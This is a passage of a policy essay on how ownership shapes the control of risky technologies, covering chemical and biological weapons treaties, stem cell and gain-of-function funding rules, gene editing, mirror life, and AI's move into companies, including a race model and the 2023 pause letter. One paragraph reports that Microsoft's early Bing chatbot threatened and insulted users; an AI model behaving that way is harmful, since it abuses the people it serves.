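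*A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) calls the Montreal Protocol a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers and contrasts it with the slower phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide. The American government had pressed for cuts in CFCs but sought exemptions for methyl bromide to protect American market share. Although the treaty and the scientific concern about ozone were the same, the control was weaker for methyl bromide, whose industry expected to lose from it.

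State ownership did not make the CFC limits easier to accept either. The Soviet Union, whose factories belonged to the state, obtained a clause that let it finish CFC plants already in its five-year plan. Russia then missed the 1996 deadline for ending production, although its economic collapse may explain this better than the plants' history of state ownership.

### Inspecting chemical companies

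Negotiators working on a chemical weapons ban had to deal with an industry they could not close. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint pen ink and mustard gas. Inspectors would have to enter ordinary factories without exposing their trade secrets.

Ownership became an issue in these talks almost at once. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections of any site that a government owned or controlled. The Soviet Union objected that this would open every Soviet factory to inspection but exempt most American ones. In 1986 the United States amended the proposal to cover private sites too.

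The prospect of inspections alarmed chemical companies, but their trade associations decided to help design them instead of fighting them. They wanted to protect the industry's reputation because Iraq had bought ingredients and equipment for its chemical weapons from Western firms. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives promised to work for a chemical weapons treaty. Companies opened plants for trial inspections, from which negotiators learned what inspectors needed to see and what companies could keep secret.

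The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, divides chemicals into lists by their danger and commercial uses. Governments must declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities, and international inspectors visit some of them. A member can also demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host may then cover sensitive equipment or shut down computers, a practice called "managed access", but it must try to address the inspectors' concerns in some other way. An annex sets out how inspectors must protect confidential information.

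Like the agreement on CFCs, the treaty penalised countries that did not join. Three years after it took effect, members had to stop trading a group of chemicals, including thiodiglycol, with non-members. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied in favour and warned that American companies might lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country did not join. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

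Companies had agreed to let foreign inspectors into their plants, but the American government then weakened the inspections for reasons that went beyond trade secrets. The Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. In 1998 Congress passed a law that let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspectors. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in November 1969. Because the government owned the programme, he could end it by announcement, much as Eisenhower had suspended nuclear tests.

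The Soviet government signed the convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and did some medical work. Its institutes and factories also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases for the military. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until 1992, later said it had employed about 30,000 people.

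The Soviet state owned and funded both Biopreparat's weapons programme and its civilian cover, so no private investor profited, and the state could punish anyone who talked. Soviet officials suspected the United States of hiding a weapons programme in the same way. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

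Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Russian officials visited plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, among other places. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s, largely because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations, visits and investigations. American drug companies opposed routine visits. Their main concern was losing trade secrets. A valuable product may depend on a particular strain of microbe and the conditions in which it grows, so an inspector who took a small sample could carry away a secret that took years of research. A visit that found nothing might also lead customers to think the company had been under suspicion.

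Drug companies also had less to gain than chemical companies. Their exports did not face a trade ban if the talks failed, and the protocol would not create a market for a new product. They preferred to limit investigations to cases where someone had evidence of a violation.

By 2001 the negotiators had softened the text to meet many of these concerns. The United States rejected it that July anyway, and the talks collapsed. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the text would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The first objection had some force, because a fermenter can be switched quickly from making vaccine to making a weapon.

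The American government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that its agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and had used commercially available equipment to build a small factory for harmless germs. They also planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal. The protocol would have required the government to declare many of its biodefence laboratories and might have required it to admit foreign visitors.

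European countries also had large drug industries, yet their governments wanted to continue with the protocol. This suggests that commercial objections alone did not decide the American position. The companies' lobbying made rejection easier, but the United States would probably have rejected the protocol without it, because of military secrecy and doubts about the inspections.

### Vaynman and Volpe's rival theory

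The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain such outcomes without referring to who owns a technology. They start from two problems that any arms control agreement has to solve. The parties need enough information to catch cheating, but they will not accept inspections that expose too many other secrets.

The first problem depends on whether the military and civilian versions of a technology look different. Guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks much like one that makes material for bombs. The second problem depends on how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces from a nuclear plant, but in a drone factory they may learn about many other weapons and products.

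Agreement should therefore be hardest to reach when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions look alike. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". Inspectors would need extensive access to detect a violation, and that access would expose sensitive information.

They tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies instead of a few chosen examples. Some technologies changed category over time, which gave 29 cases:

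| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. Both produced agreements. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many produced agreements, with limited inspections or none. |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Three produced agreements, with narrow terms or close inspection. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970. Only biotechnology produced one, the Biological Weapons Convention. |

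Rockets provide some of the best evidence, because missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart while governments continued to own both. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while larger rockets launched spacecraft from well-known sites. American officials could distinguish them from a distance and stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles.

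Arms control in space, by contrast, became harder. In 1967, when American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for, governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the American and Soviet militaries both relied on satellites for many tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the Space Shuttle as a weapon. The shuttle belonged to the American government, so private ownership did not cause the difficulty.

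The evidence is less convincing for the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, the pair that matters most here. Vaynman and Volpe describe both kinds of weapon as confined to specialised military units, and both civilian industries as widespread. Yet they class chemical technology among those with few uses, because its military role is narrow, and put modern biotechnology in the dead zone. If they had treated the two alike, the theory would not explain why only the chemical treaty has inspectors. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for the theory because it cannot be verified, even though states signed it.

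Their list leaves out encryption, which they treat as a support technology, and CFCs, which are not weapons. Encryption would fit the dead zone well because, as Diffie and Landau note, a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is indistinguishable from one that protects a top-secret message. The CFC phase-out avoided this problem because the treaty came to forbid nearly all production, whoever the customer was. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee had wanted the same advantage in 1946, when it proposed to make any nationally owned uranium mine a violation.

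Widespread use and private ownership don't always go together. State-owned Soviet factories made trucks, aircraft and chemicals for the whole economy, while private American utilities own reactors, which have few uses. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, nationalising a widespread technology would do little to make a treaty on it easier to verify, because inspectors would still see the same secrets. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone for this reason, and suggest that governments regulate what states do with it rather than what they possess.

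Private ownership tends to make a technology widespread, because companies earn more by finding new customers and uses, and competition lowers the price. Armies then buy the cheap commercial version. Encryption followed this path, going from a state near-monopoly to a standard part of business software in about 25 years. A study that compares technologies by how widely people use them will attribute the results to spread, even where private ownership caused that spread.

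## Biological research rules tied to public money, 2001–2026

Governments failed to control encryption partly because companies and programmers could build it without government help. Much of the most disputed biology after 2001 still depended on public grants, so governments could try to stop it by refusing to fund it. How well this worked depended largely on whether anyone else wanted to fund the research.

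### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can grow into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hope to use them to study disease and repair tissue. Scientists normally obtain them by destroying an embryo a few days old, usually one left over from fertility treatment. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin therefore used private money, some of it from the biotechnology company Geron, when he first isolated the cells in 1998.

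Federal agencies could still pay for research on cells that someone else had extracted from embryos. On 9 August 2001 President Bush limited this funding to cell lines (populations of cells grown from a single embryo) that already existed. Scientists with federal grants who also wanted to use newer lines often bought a second set of equipment to avoid spending federal money on them. President Obama's administration repealed the limit on 9 March 2009, according to *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015).

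States and private donors soon began funding stem cell research too. In 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion over ten years. Lomax, Hall and Lo (2007) say in *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* that this made the state's new institute one of the world's largest funders of the field. Connecticut promised $100 million over ten years and New York $600 million over eleven. The Starr Foundation, a charity, gave $50 million to three institutions in New York City. At Harvard, Douglas Melton used private money to create 17 new stem cell lines by 2004 and shared them with other scientists.

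In the mid-2000s, the NIH was spending about $40 million a year on human embryonic stem cells, while California had promised an average of $300 million a year. These figures overstate the gap, because California's money also paid for buildings and other kinds of stem cell, and lawsuits held up most of it until 2007.

Vakili and colleagues found that the federal limit had no significant overall effect on the amount of American research. After a short lag, publications on embryonic stem cells kept pace with those in similar fields. The work became concentrated in the states that paid for it, and American scientists collaborated more with colleagues in countries with looser rules. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated in 2012 that American output fell 35–40% below the level they would otherwise have expected, but mainly between 2001 and 2003. The funding limit therefore probably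 delayed the research by a few years and moved some of it.

This was not quite a failure, since Bush objected to taxpayers paying for the destruction of embryos and had not tried to forbid private work. But *Stem Cell Promise, Interrupted* describes how Missouri lawmakers tried for five years to make the research a crime, until voters protected it in the state constitution in 2006.

Germany used criminal law to restrict embryonic stem cell research. Russo (2005) explains in *Follow the Money* that German scientists could not create new embryonic stem cell lines and could import only those that foreign laboratories had made before 2002. These rules applied whether the funding was public or private. Oliver Brüstle, a stem cell scientist in Bonn, said he thought every day about moving abroad.

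California's institute also set binding ethical rules for the work it funded, so scientists who switched to it from another funder still had conditions to meet. Both funders' rules applied only to work they paid for, and a company that funded its own research could ignore them.

A president or an agency can tighten or loosen such limits without a new law. In January 2026 the NIH asked for comments on whether newer methods could replace embryonic stem cells (NIH, 2026). Seger (2026) reported in *Washington Update* that the agency stopped accepting new cell lines for its registry around the same time.

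### The pause on gain-of-function research

Private donors had less reason to replace federal money for experiments that make germs more dangerous. These experiments are a type of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new ability or improves an existing one. In 2011 two teams with NIH grants, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered a deadly bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters say such experiments reveal which natural mutations to watch for. Critics think the benefits are small and fear that an altered germ could escape and start a pandemic.

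Flu researchers voluntarily paused this work for about a year in early 2012. In 2014, government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu. That October, the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses spread more easily between mammals or cause worse disease. It also asked researchers already doing such work to pause, whatever the source of their funding, as BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported.

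The NIH at first identified 18 projects. The U.S. Government (2014) explained that it had stopped the work it funded by contract, but that the pause was voluntary for work already funded by a grant. The government had the most control over money it had not yet handed out. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

The government expected the pause to last about a year, but it lasted more than three. When it ended in December 2017, the NIH's director, Francis Collins, said it had paused 21 projects, 10 of which later received money through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that the exempted projects concerned flu or MERS. The 21 projects were few compared with the 1,008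 grants that the Congressional Research Service says the NIH's infectious disease institute issued in 2013.

Some researchers waited for funding to resume. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch bird flu team, said in 2017 that he hoped to resubmit proposals that the pause had put on hold. Making flu viruses more contagious had no obvious commercial market, and no state offered billions to fund the research. This probably explains why the pause displaced less research than the stem cell limit did, though nobody counted private experiments.

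From 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed proposals to enhance germs that could cause a pandemic before funding them. The magazine Reason (2025) found that the department's review panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. No other federal department set up such a review.

Private work remained outside these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that the private sector does a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Universities could also use their own money. In 2022 a team at Boston University put the spike protein of the omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. An NIH official complained that the university should have told the agency beforehand. The university answered that it had paid for the experiment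 itself and had no duty to report it. Boston's public health commission, whose rules applied regardless of who paid, had approved the experiment.

Congress had already regulated some dangerous biology without tying the rules to grants. Under laws passed in 2002, anyone who holds certain listed germs or toxins must register with the government, whoever pays for the work. In 2023 the register covered 226 organisations and 8,599 people, and the government could fine those who broke the rules. But the programme is based on a list of agents, so an experiment that makes an unlisted germ more dangerous may fall outside it.

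### The order of 2025 and the policy of 2026

After the COVID-19 pandemic, politicians who suspected a laboratory leak wanted tighter control of biological research. President Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (5 May 2025) directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Institutions that broke the new terms could lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

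The order also aimed to cover research done without federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that earlier policies had not covered this research. The order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for limiting and tracking it, and to propose a law if they lacked the power to carry out the strategy.

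Agencies could act on grants much sooner. They suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and reported that the NIH had flagged 172 further awards of all kinds. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so critics doubted that these were the experiments most likely to start a pandemic.

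The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set the permanent rules in July 2026. It forbids federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society, for example by making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. An independent panel must review borderline proposals. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new statute. A working group will "explore" rules for private research, over which the government still had no binding control more than a year after Trump's order.

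Under the policy, any company or university that takes federal money for life sciences must report its dangerous experiments every year, including those that someone else pays for. An organisation with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and is warned that refusing may count against it if it later applies for funding. Losing federal grants for five years would devastate most research universities but would not affect a company that never wanted them.

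Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had argued in 2017 for extending the pause to privately funded research, thought the policy might be too permissive or too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, and keeps the 2025 suspensions in place until the guidance and the review panel exist.

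Other recent proposals are also tied to federal funding. The NIH's draft replacement for its guidelines on recombinant DNA would cover many more hazards but would still bind only institutions that the agency supports (NIH, 2026). A bill that a Senate committee approved in July 2025 would create an independent board whose power over risky research would be limited to federal funding.

### Heritable gene editing

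Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. It became much easier after 2012, when biologists turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, into a cheap tool for cutting DNA.

In March 2015 Edward Lanphier, the head of the company Sangamo BioSciences, and four colleagues made one of the first calls for scientists not to edit human reproductive cells, even for research. Sangamo was developing treatments that edited patients' non-reproductive cells, and the group worried that public anger about embryo editing would hold such treatments back. Like DuPont in 1986, Sangamo could support a limit because it did not threaten the company's business. That December an international summit of scientists concluded that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until the technique was safe and society broadly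 agreed.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He owned biotechnology companies and was on unpaid leave from his university. Investigators in Guangdong province said that he had raised the money himself and deliberately avoided supervision. He told a conference in Hong Kong that he had paid the patients' costs and that university start-up funds had covered some of the DNA sequencing. Documents that the news site STAT described in 2019 named public bodies as funders, so it is unclear to what extent the experiment was privately funded.

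China had rules against implanting edited embryos, but they carried no criminal penalties and did not stop He Jiankui from doing it. In December 2019 a court instead convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Congress, the NIH and the international summit had no power over him.

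In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. They wanted each government to promise, without a treaty, not to allow the practice for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and to hold a public debate before allowing it afterwards. Governments did not adopt the plan together, but many countries already had their own bans. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited the practice, a few with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

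The laws in the table apply whether the money is public or private:

| Country | Rule on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Crime since 1991 | 5 years |
| United Kingdom | Crime | 10 years |
| Canada | Crime since 2004 | 10 years |
| China | Crime since 2021 | 7 years |
| United States | The drug regulator may not consider an application | No specific offence |

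In the United States, anyone who wants to implant an edited embryo needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to run a trial. Since December 2015, Congress has attached a condition to the FDA's budget that forbids the agency to consider such applications and treats any that are submitted as not received. This condition on public money also stops private companies, because they need the FDA's permission. Congress has to renew it with each budget. It does not cover laboratory research, such as the 2017 work in Oregon in which scientists edited embryos without federal money and did not implant them.

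Several companies began raising money for embryo editing in 2025. Preventive, a public benefit corporation in California, announced about $30 million in funding. Its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless research showed the method was safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had considered working in countries where embryo editing might be legal, such as the United Arab Emirates. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also hoped to prevent inherited disease.

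Established gene therapy companies disagreed with the start-ups. In May 2025 their trade association and two scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. This split suggests that a company's position on this issue depends more on what it hopes to sell than on whether it is privately owned.

### Britain's embryo licences

Britain regulates the use of embryos, whoever pays for the work. A government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing authority in 1984, six years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born. The main public funder of medical research and a doctors' college ran a voluntary scheme until Parliament could act. Some members of Parliament wanted to ban embryo research, and many scientists supported licensing partly because they feared a ban.

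The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority issues the licences and inspects licence holders. The Act covers state hospitals, university laboratories and private clinics alike. It also forbids keeping an embryo for research beyond 14 days.

Britain's licensing system has worked alongside a commercial industry. Patients paid privately for roughly three quarters of British IVF cycles in 2023, and clinics' fees provide most of the licensing authority's income. The system has also allowed some controversial research. In 2016 the authority allowed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit embryos in the laboratory, but the team was not permitted to implant them.

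Britain's handling of mitochondrial donation offers a closer comparison with the American approach. In this treatment, doctors replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with those of a donor. Mitochondria contain a little DNA, which a daughter can pass on. Parliament allowed the treatment under licence in 2015, and a clinic in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025. In the United States, the rule on heritable changes barred the FDA from considering it. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York doctor, announced that he had used a similar method for a patient and had transferred the embryo in Mexico. Both countries' laws bound private clinics, but only Britain's allowed a clinic to offer the treatment, under inspection.

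British law cannot control what happens abroad either. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by their predicted intelligence or height, but the *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some patients had obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to an American company for ranking. Within one country, though, a licensing requirement can cover both publicly and privately funded work, which no funding condition has done.

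### Mirror-image life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, and when scientists began to argue against trying, there were no products based on one for sale.

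In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might cause unprecedented harm. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably not infect mirror ones. The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe. They also asked funders to say they would not support the work. One of the group, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the project.

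The American government became the most important funder to refuse money for creating mirror organisms. Its July 2026 policy treats this work as a way of making a biological agent more harmful, so it bars federal funding where the consequences could be serious. The policy does not bind private laboratories. No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, 虎嗅网 reports, and scientists were divided about a ban. Building a mirror bacterium as a weapon would violate the Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty has no inspectors.

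Mirror bacteria are easier to give up than embryonic stem cells because no patients, companies or states are waiting for them. Adamala lost a research project but no source of income. Mirror bacteria are also easier to give up because they would endanger whoever built them, and the scientists best placed to do so were among those who gave the warning. Biologists had also postponed a few experiments in 1974, before genetic engineering was an industry, when they thought the danger might be immediate.

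Commercial interest is greater in mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce, than in mirror organisms. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they could be used in long-lasting drugs. The 2024 group did not want to stop this research. Ting Zhu, a leading mirror-image chemist in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror organism was still far off and that broad restrictions might block useful work. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, because it could make these drugs much cheaper to produce but is also one of the main parts a mirror bacterium would need.

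## AI's move from universities to companies, and the first calls to pause and license it, 2012–2024

Modern AI, like genetic engineering, began in universities. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto used a program called AlexNet to win a contest in recognising objects in photographs. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. They trained it in under a week on two graphics processors designed for video games. The next year Google bought the small company the three had formed. A little over ten years later, companies were building nearly all the leading models, and few of these companies needed grants.

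### The shift in numbers

The research group Epoch AI lists AI models it considers notable for setting records, historical importance or frequent citation. Universities released most of them each year until 2014. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable models from companies and two from governments in 2023. It leaves out universities, which released 15 models that year and worked on another 21 with companies. When these are included, companies alone released roughly 60% of the total.

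By 2025 industry's share of notable models was 91.6%. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, attributes 87 of 2025's 95 notable models to companies, one to a university and five to companies and universities together. Epoch AI picks the models by hand and revises its list, so figures from different editions are not exactly comparable, but this cannot explain so large a change.

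The shift to companies came earlier for the largest models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry built 11% of the biggest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Global computing capacity for AI has since multiplied by about 3.3 each year, or 36 over three years, mostly because large cloud companies have built more data centres.

Companies hired about the same share of new AI PhDs in 2024 as in 2012, even though universities had almost disappeared from the list of notable models by then. Stanford HAI counts the AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in companies, universities or government. Companies hired 49% of them in 2010, 66% in 2012, 77% in 2022 and 65% in 2024. Universities accounted for most of the growth in hiring after 2022, as their intake rose from 79 to 145. A shortage of young researchers probably does not explain why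 universities produced so few notable models, but the figures do not cover the professors who left for industry.

### Why grant conditions stopped working

The main thing universities lacked was money for computing. Neural networks tend to improve when developers make them larger and train them on more data, and both need more processors. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its head, Sam Altman, said the model had cost more than $100 million to train. The US National Science Foundation was then giving each of its AI research institutes about $20 million over five years, so training GPT-4 would have used up the grants of five institutes. OpenAI started as a charity in 2015 and began taking investors' money in 2019 to pay for computing.

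Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls the lack of state involvement in AI a departure from the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Governments probably stayed out because companies expected to sell AI to ordinary customers. Nobody could sell an atomic bomb that way, and in the 1950s utilities had to be coaxed into buying reactors. Cost does not explain the difference, since the United States had paid for the Manhattan Project, which cost far more than GPT-4.

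The NIH set rules for recombinant DNA research as a condition of its grants. If a government agency had done the same for AI in 2025 and forbidden its grant-holders to train large models, the rule could have covered at most the six notable models that universities built alone or with companies, and some of those universities were Chinese. The rule would not have affected the other developers, because they would have had no grants to lose.

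The move into companies also made the leading work harder for outsiders to examine. Academics had usually published their methods, but in 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed the size of their biggest models.

Klyman and Piliero argue that private development makes AI much harder to control than nuclear weapons, because no government has a monopoly on the chips, the talent or the knowledge. They add that companies look for loopholes when a lot of money is at stake, as the chipmaker Nvidia did when it repeatedly got round American export controls. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that frontier AI is fairly easy to regulate by law, because only a few firms build it.

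How easily governments can control AI depends partly on the stage of development. Training the most capable model takes a huge data centre, which few companies can afford and none can easily hide. But once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, and Klyman and Piliero note that many models only one generation behind the best are freely available. The high cost of training may therefore give governments a period in which control is feasible, but only until other developers can match the model cheaply.

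### A model of the race

Rivalry between developers is a separate obstacle to a pause. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), before most of today's AI companies existed. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

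Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on its hostility, *e*. A team with an *e* of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. There are *n* teams, and their ability varies between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is small, ability makes little difference, so a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions.

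The teams settle at the level of safety where none of them would gain by changing its own choice. If no team knows how able it or anyone else is, that level is

safety = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or 1, if the formula gives a larger number.

Two fully hostile teams with *µ* = 1 both start at complete safety. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 1 to it and losing is worth 0, so it gains 0.01. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where winning is worth half as much and the gain from another cut equals the loss. The race then ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time.

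The table uses the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to work out the chance of disaster in other cases, all with *µ* = 1:

| Hostility | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Its own ability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Its own ability | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

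More teams and more hostility both raise the risk here, although extra teams can lower it if ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, because a strong and careful team is then more likely to win. Knowing more about their own and their rivals' abilities also leads teams to take more risks. A team that knows it is weak takes chances to catch up, and a leader that can see a close rival takes chances to stay ahead. This complicates arms control, because inspectors would reveal how far each side had got. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

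The teams in the model have no owners, so a company, a university and an army would all lose the same amount in a disaster, whereas a real company can lose no more than it owns. The model also has no regulator, as a reader pointed out on the LessWrong forum's page *AI arms race*. It also leaves out the risk of war. *AI race*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives that risk as a reason to worry more about a race between governments than one between firms.

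Ownership could still affect the model's inputs. Armstrong and colleagues recommend persuading teams to merge, but competition law may prevent companies from doing so. Ball warns that even sharing safety research might break that law. A government could merge its country's companies by nationalising them. But suppose five companies with a hostility of 0.5 became two national projects with a hostility of 1, because the two states were military rivals. The risk would stay at 67% if everyone knew everyone's ability, and would fall only from 60% to 50% if nobody did. In this model, nationalisation helps only if the states are not much more hostile to each other than the companies were.

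Customers may also prefer a safer product, whereas precautions in the model can only slow a team down. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, and he presented its truthfulness and its refusal of harmful requests as advantages over rival models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, suggested safety scorecards so that companies would compete on trustworthiness. Hausman's finding on reactor safety also suggests that caution can be profitable.

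To win customers from Google, Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Within days it had to restrict conversations because the chatbot threatened and insulted some users. Users could see these faults, and bad publicity made Microsoft act quickly. Users are much less able to judge whether a model might help somebody else build a weapon, so competition gives companies less reason to prevent that kind of harm.

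### The pause letter

About two weeks after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

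The signatories cited human cloning and gain-of-function research as work that society had already paused. They also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that it might at some point be important to limit the growth of computing used for new models, and said that point had come. But they did not explain how anyone would verify a pause (Fortune, 2023).

More than 1,100 people had signed when the letter appeared, and 27,565 had by early May. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, signed, but his company was not about to train a rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who also signed, had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier in the month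 the letter appeared. Most of the signatories, including the DeepMind researchers, had no power to stop a large training run.

The biologists who postponed a few experiments in 1974 kept their salaries and grants. A leading AI company that paused in 2023 would have had to delay its next main product and keep paying for staff and chips while its rivals caught up.

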